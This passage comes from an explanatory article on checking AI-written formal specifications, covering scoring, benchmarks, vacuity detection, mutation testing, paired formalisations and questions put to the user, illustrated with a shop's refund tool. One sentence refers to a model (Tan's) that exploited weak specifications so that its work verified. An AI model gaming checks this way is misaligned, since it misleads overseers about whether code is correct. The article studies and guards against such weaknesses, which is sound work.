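for every x:  x in result  ==>  x in a and x in b
no element appears twice in result
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies", so the first line restricts what may be in the result but doesn't require anything to be there. Replacing it with `<==>` ("if and only if") repairs this. Take a = [1, 2, 3] and b = [2, 3, 4], for which the correct output is [2, 3]:

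| Output | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [2, 3], correct | Accepts | Accepts |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |

Both versions are sound on this example, but completeness is 50% for the first and 100% for the second. A function that always returned an empty list would provably meet the version reviewers rated "strong". In the same evaluation, automated tests found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent.

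The result depends on how we alter the outputs. Both versions also accept [3, 2], which is a mistake only if the order of the elements matters. If the recorded output of a call to the refund tool contains only the new total for A17, no alteration can damage another order, so a contract without a frame condition could score 100%.

Preconditions need their own tests. If a generated refund contract requires `amount <= 20`, it doesn't cover a valid request for 50 euros, so its postcondition can't fail on that request. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which tests contracts for Java, therefore measures soundness (which it calls correctness) and completeness separately for preconditions and postconditions.

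These measurements can also improve the models. *SpecRL* (2026) rewards a model for writing Dafny specifications that reject wrong examples, which should discourage weak specifications like those Tan's model exploited.

### What generated specifications have caught

Some of the earliest evidence comes from Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects. Lahiri reports that in a 2024 study, postconditions that models wrote from natural-language descriptions caught one in eight of these bugs. They included bugs missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers likely invariants from a program's behavior when it runs. A model can instead use a comment to guess what the program should do. GPT-4's postconditions were considerably more sound and complete than those of the other models in the study, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama. Current models are much stronger, so the one-in-eight figure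 is mainly of historical interest.

Document formats are easier to specify because someone has usually written the rules down. In 3DGen, another system Lahiri describes, AI agents turn the prose of internet standards into specifications in a small language for binary formats. A verified tool then generates the parser from the specification, so nobody has to prove separately that the two match. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 network formats. The shop could do something similar for its tool-call format if it first wrote the format down.

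Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, went much further and generated specifications for whole systems. They chose a C compiler, a machine-learning framework, an operating-system kernel and a database engine, all written by coding agents. Together these have 277,000 lines of code and 8,549 functions. FM-Agent works from the top of each program down:

1. It starts with the functions that nothing else calls, and writes their specifications from the code and from background documents such as the C standard.
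2. From each caller, it works out what the caller passes to a function and what it needs back.
3. It merges the needs of all the callers. The function must accept an input that any caller may send, and its result must satisfy every caller.
4. A language model reasons through the function block by block, in the style of Hoare logic, and checks whether the result meets the specification.
5. If it seems not to, an agent writes a test for the whole system. FM-Agent reports the bug only if one of at most ten attempts triggers it.

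Running FM-Agent on the four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, and found 522 new bugs, 339 of them in the compiler. Developers had already tested three of the systems, in one case with a review by several AI agents. But FM-Agent's specifications are in natural language and a language model does the reasoning, so a function that passes may still be wrong.

### Why specifications taken from code miss its bugs

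One of the compiler's functions decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it immediately rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 letters. Claude Code, which wrote the function, left out `n`, so the function wrongly rejects the keyword `nullptr`. When a model wrote a specification from this function alone, it included the 16 letters as a rule, so the faulty code satisfied the specification. The specification based on the callers required the function to recognise the keywords of every C standard from C89 to C23, so the code failed.

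The same could happen in the shop if a helper function that is meant to return how much of an order can still be refunded returns `paid` by mistake. A model that reads only the function's code would conclude that it returns the amount paid. The refund wrapper, which calls the function, compares each refund request with the result, which suggests that the function should return `paid - refunded`. Reading the caller helps only if the caller is correct, since a mistake in how it uses the result would become part of the specification.

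Ding and colleagues also ran a reduced version of FM-Agent on the compiler. It wrote specifications from the code alone and found 57 bugs, while the full version found 339. But the reduced version also skipped the block-by-block reasoning and asked a model directly whether each function met its specification, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the source of the specifications. A third version that wrote specifications from the code alone but kept the block-by-block reasoning would have separated the two effects.

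More direct evidence comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They gave models a written requirement together with a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. The 1,403 programs were solutions to 500 contest problems, and 903 of them were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail for a wrong program. Sometimes it succeeded, for one of two reasons, which we can illustrate with a refund wrapper that tests `amount <= paid` and ignores earlier refunds:

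| Kind of specification | Example | Result for the faulty wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | The new total never exceeds `paid` | Verification fails, as it should |
| Weak | The total never decreases | Verification succeeds |
| Misled by the code | The wrapper accepts a positive amount exactly if it is at most `paid` | Verification succeeds |

Better prompts didn't completely solve the problem. For correct programs, adding the requirement to the prompt didn't raise the share of specifications that passed verification. This isn't surprising, because a specification that only describes the code passes too. Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, which reasons about programs in natural language. It predicted whether a program met its requirement better than the formal specifications did. So an engineer who asks a model to "add contracts to this code" and sees every proof succeed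 has learned little about whether the code is right.

### Scores for specifications and for proofs

Specifications are also harder to score than proofs, because a benchmark for them needs examples of right and wrong behaviour. The programs in *VERINA* (2025) have a median of 5 correct and 12 incorrect examples each.

In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write Rocq specifications for 164 small programming problems. These specifications often can't be run on an example, because they contain phrases such as "for every position i", so a language model tried to prove that they accept each example instead. On average, each problem had 756 correct examples, plus 10 incorrect ones. A specification passed if the model proved that it accepts every correct example and didn't prove that it accepts any incorrect one.

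The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28.05% of the problems, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1.22%. These scores also reflect how well the models write proofs. Experts had written and reviewed a reference specification for every problem, but when asked to prove that each one accepts all the correct examples, even the best prover succeeded for only 30.49%. The best model's 28.05% is therefore close to what good specifications could have scored in this test. A smaller bias raises the scores. Nobody used a proof to check the model's judgment that a specification rejected an incorrect example, so some weak specifications may have passed.

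Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, avoided much of this difficulty by having models write formulas that an SMT solver can check. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted every correct example and rejected the outputs of every buggy program in the test. Their models were small ones. Here are these results beside some for proofs:

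| What the system had to write | System | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifications for 164 small problems | Six models, the newest from late 2025 | 1.22% to 28.05% passed |
| Specifications for similar problems (HumanEval+) | GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash | 18% to 42% correct |
| Specifications for harder problems (LiveCodeBench) | GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash | 9% to 28% correct |
| Verified Lean code for given specifications, a pilot set | Tan's search program around a fixed model | 69.2%, compared with 46.2% for simple repair |
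| Proofs or refutations for VERINA's 189 tasks | EasyProver, October 2026 | 100% resolved |

The tasks, models and amounts of computing differ between rows, and EasyProver used a much stronger model than any of the specification tests did, so the table doesn't measure how much harder specifications are to write. The specification problems were also short and clearly described, and none required a model to work out what a shop owes its customers.

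### Learned contracts for tools

A company with a hundred tools may not have time to write a contract for each. Suresh Babu and Iyer had language models infer the contracts from tool descriptions, schemas, documentation and records of past calls. Each contract lists what a tool needs and what it produces, and labels the tool's risk. For example, a tool that updates a calendar event needs an event identifier and produces an updated event. A filter uses the contracts to show the agent only the tool it needs next.

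They tested this on 100 synthetic tools and 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. The figures are averages over four models:

| What the agent sees | Success | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 tools | 0.775 | 26,172 |
| One tool at a time, chosen with hand-written contracts | 0.990 | 2,532 |
| One tool at a time, chosen with learned contracts | 0.980 | 2,528 |

The difference between 0.980 and 0.990 comes entirely from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suresh Babu and Iyer left out a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, which failed almost every task even with hand-written contracts.

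Documentation was enough to recover the preconditions almost perfectly in this benchmark, but records of past calls were better for effects. The documentation for a calendar search implied that it returns a list of events, so a model listed that as the effect. The next tool needed one event's identifier, and the filter hid that tool because nothing seemed to produce an identifier. The filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps with contracts from documentation, and in every step with records of the state before and after each call.

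Successful calls reveal much less about preconditions. If every recorded refund went to the owner of the order, the tool might require this, or nobody else might have asked for a refund. A refused call from someone other than the owner would be better evidence, but the experiments used mostly successful calls. These came from correct solutions to benchmark tasks, so they probably showed exactly the effects the evaluation needed. Records from a real shop would contain gaps and errors.

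The contracts also use a fixed vocabulary of state variables, which someone has to choose in advance. A precondition can require that a variable such as the event identifier be available, but it can't compare numbers, so it can't express `refunded + amount <= paid`. The contracts help an agent choose a tool, but the tool still needs its own contract to keep refunds from exceeding the amount paid.

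### Vacuity detection

A generated contract can be vacuous, like the proof for the 5,000-euro hotel booking. If it requires `amount > 0` in one line and `amount < 0` in another, every implementation satisfies it. Vacuity detection looks for such cases by checking whether any run can reach the condition the proof is about.

Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, used this on a C library from AWS with 169 published proofs. They found no new bugs in the library but several errors in the specifications. In one, a simplified version of which looks like this, the check never ran:

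```
if (a < b - 5 && a >= b + 5) {
    assert(c > 0);
}
```

No ordinary number is both below b − 5 and at least b + 5. AWS's team had measured which lines their proofs covered, but the measurements didn't expose the mistake, which may have been there for years.

A different error involved a byte buffer, a block of memory with a capacity and a length. The capacity is how many bytes fit, and the length is how many are in use. A valid buffer must either have a capacity of 0 or point to actual memory. The specification tested the length instead:

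```
written:   len == 0  or  buf points to memory
intended:  cap == 0  or  buf points to memory
```

A buffer with length 0, capacity 100 and no memory behind it satisfies the written condition. Because the buffer appears to have room for 100 bytes, a function that appends one would write to an invalid address. This fault had stayed hidden because other preconditions happened to ensure that the memory existed. After Priya and colleagues reported it, AWS reviewed its code and found many related problems.

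Priya and colleagues found the buffer error through a more accurate description of how memory allocation works and sanity checks other than vacuity detection. Vacuity detection only catches conditions that never apply. It couldn't have found this error, because plenty of buffers satisfy the condition and the proofs reach their assertions. It can also produce false alarms, for example when a compiler copies an assertion to several places and one copy is unreachable.

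### Deliberately broken programs

A specification should reject a broken program. Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, suggested testing whether specifications for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, do this. We make small changes to the program, called mutations, and run the verifier on each version. If a broken version still verifies, the specification is probably missing something.

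For the refund tool, we can compare the bare limit, 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid, with the full contract, including the rule about when the tool may refuse:

| Broken version | Limit only | Full contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares the amount with `paid` and ignores earlier refunds | Rejected | Rejected |
| Refuses every request | Accepted | Rejected |
| Sets `refunded` to 0 on all other orders | Accepted | Rejected |
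| Pays whoever is logged in | Accepted | Rejected |
| Tells strangers how much is left on an order | Accepted | Accepted |

The last row shows a gap in the full contract, which doesn't mention error messages. To find the gap, someone has to think of that broken version, because automatic mutations usually swap an operator or change a number and are unlikely to produce a message that leaks private data. Lahiri likewise says that altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make.

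A changed program can pass without revealing a weakness in the contract. For example, changing `amount > 0` to `amount >= 1` makes no difference when amounts are whole euros, so the contract should accept both versions. When a verifier runs out of time on a broken program, this may look like a rejection even though the verifier hasn't found a fault. A contract that rejects everything would also reject every broken program, so the test must check that the contract accepts the correct one.

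### Comparing two formalisations

If a model translates the same requirement twice and a solver proves the two formulas equivalent, they can still both be wrong, because the model may have made the same mistake twice. Dai and colleagues give an example in which the requirement is to return the last position at which a list of numbers decreases, or −1 if it never does. Of 30 attempts by one model, 8 shared a mistake that allows −1 for every list, and only 5 were correct, so a majority vote would pick the wrong formula. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is 1, counting positions from 0, but that formula would also accept −1.

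To make repeated mistakes less likely, Dai and colleagues force the model to write the two formulas in different ways:

1. The model writes 10 specifications in ordinary logical notation.
2. A program cuts these into pieces and turns the pieces into the vocabulary of two new languages. Both languages can express all 10, but with formulas of different shapes.
3. The model writes 10 new specifications in each language.
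4. A solver looks for a pair, one from each language, that is equivalent. If there is none, the method gives no answer.

Among the accepted specifications that allowed every correct example, this method rejected 98.6% of the buggy programs on HumanEval+, compared with 92.8% for the best alternative. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the figures were 96.2% and 78.3%. (Dai and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the opposite way round from Lahiri.)

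The method gives an answer for only 29.81% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.76% of LiveCodeBench tasks. This low coverage is less of a weakness because the model's initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39.17% and 12.97% of tasks, respectively. Voting gave answers for 73.27% and 48.77%, so many of them must have been wrong.

It still isn't safe to use an accepted specification without reading it. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 56% of accepted specifications failed at least one test or left the solver without an answer on at least one. Using two languages instead of one made shared mistakes only somewhat less common. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way in 21.88% of cases on HumanEval+, down from 25.23% with a single language. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.07% to 5.72%.

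### Asking the user

Disagreement between formalisations can be useful because it shows where the request is ambiguous. One of Dai and colleagues' tasks asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another. The description doesn't cover an empty word. For this case, 8 of 10 specifications in one language gave "no", and all 10 in the other gave "yes". A person needs to resolve the ambiguity, because voting can't show which answer was intended.

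TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, turns such disagreements into short questions. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they differ, and asks the user whether an output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%, and participants found the work less demanding. But the study was small and used benchmark problems, and the system's own developers ran it.

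For the refund tool, a useful question might be, "If 50 euros can still be refunded and the customer asks for 60, should the tool refuse or pay 50?" Both options keep refunds within the limit, and a manager who can't read a postcondition can still choose between them. The answer can then become a test kept with the code.

TiCoder can miss an error if the user answers a question wrongly, which is more likely after twenty similar questions. It can also miss an error if all the candidate programs share an assumption, because they then give the same outputs and there is no disagreement to ask about.

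### One mistake in the code, the tests and the specification

The hardest errors to find are those that one model makes everywhere. Suppose the shop's manager asks for a tool that accepts returns "within 90 days" and means 90 days from delivery. A model takes this to mean 90 days from the order date, and writes the code, the tests and the contract accordingly. The checks might then turn out like this:

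| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Proof | Succeeds, because the code matches the contract |
| Tests | Pass, because their expected results count from the order date too |
| Soundness and completeness | Both look perfect if the model also supplied the examples |
| Vacuity detection | No warning, because some returns are in time and others are late |
| Broken programs | The contract rejects versions with 89 or 91 days |
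| Second formalisation by the same model | Probably agrees with the first |
| Question to the manager | Reveals the mistake if the two dates lead to different answers |

The question would have to describe something like an order that the customer placed 95 days ago and received 88 days ago. TiCoder would show the user such a case only if at least one candidate program counted the days from delivery.

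FM-Agent has a similar limit. To confirm a bug in the C compiler, it can compare the result with the result from GCC, which other people wrote. Where no such reference exists, as with the shop's refund rules, it compares the result with its own generated specification.

Using a second model for the tests may help a little, but Dai and colleagues point to evidence that different models' errors are correlated too. An independent source of expected results is better. Someone who knows the shop's terms could work out the right answer for a dozen past orders, including awkward ones, before seeing what the model wrote. Employees' past decisions on returns can provide more examples. Some may be exceptions, such as those from the Christmas when the shop accepted returns for 100 days, and the manager has to decide whether those belong in the contract.
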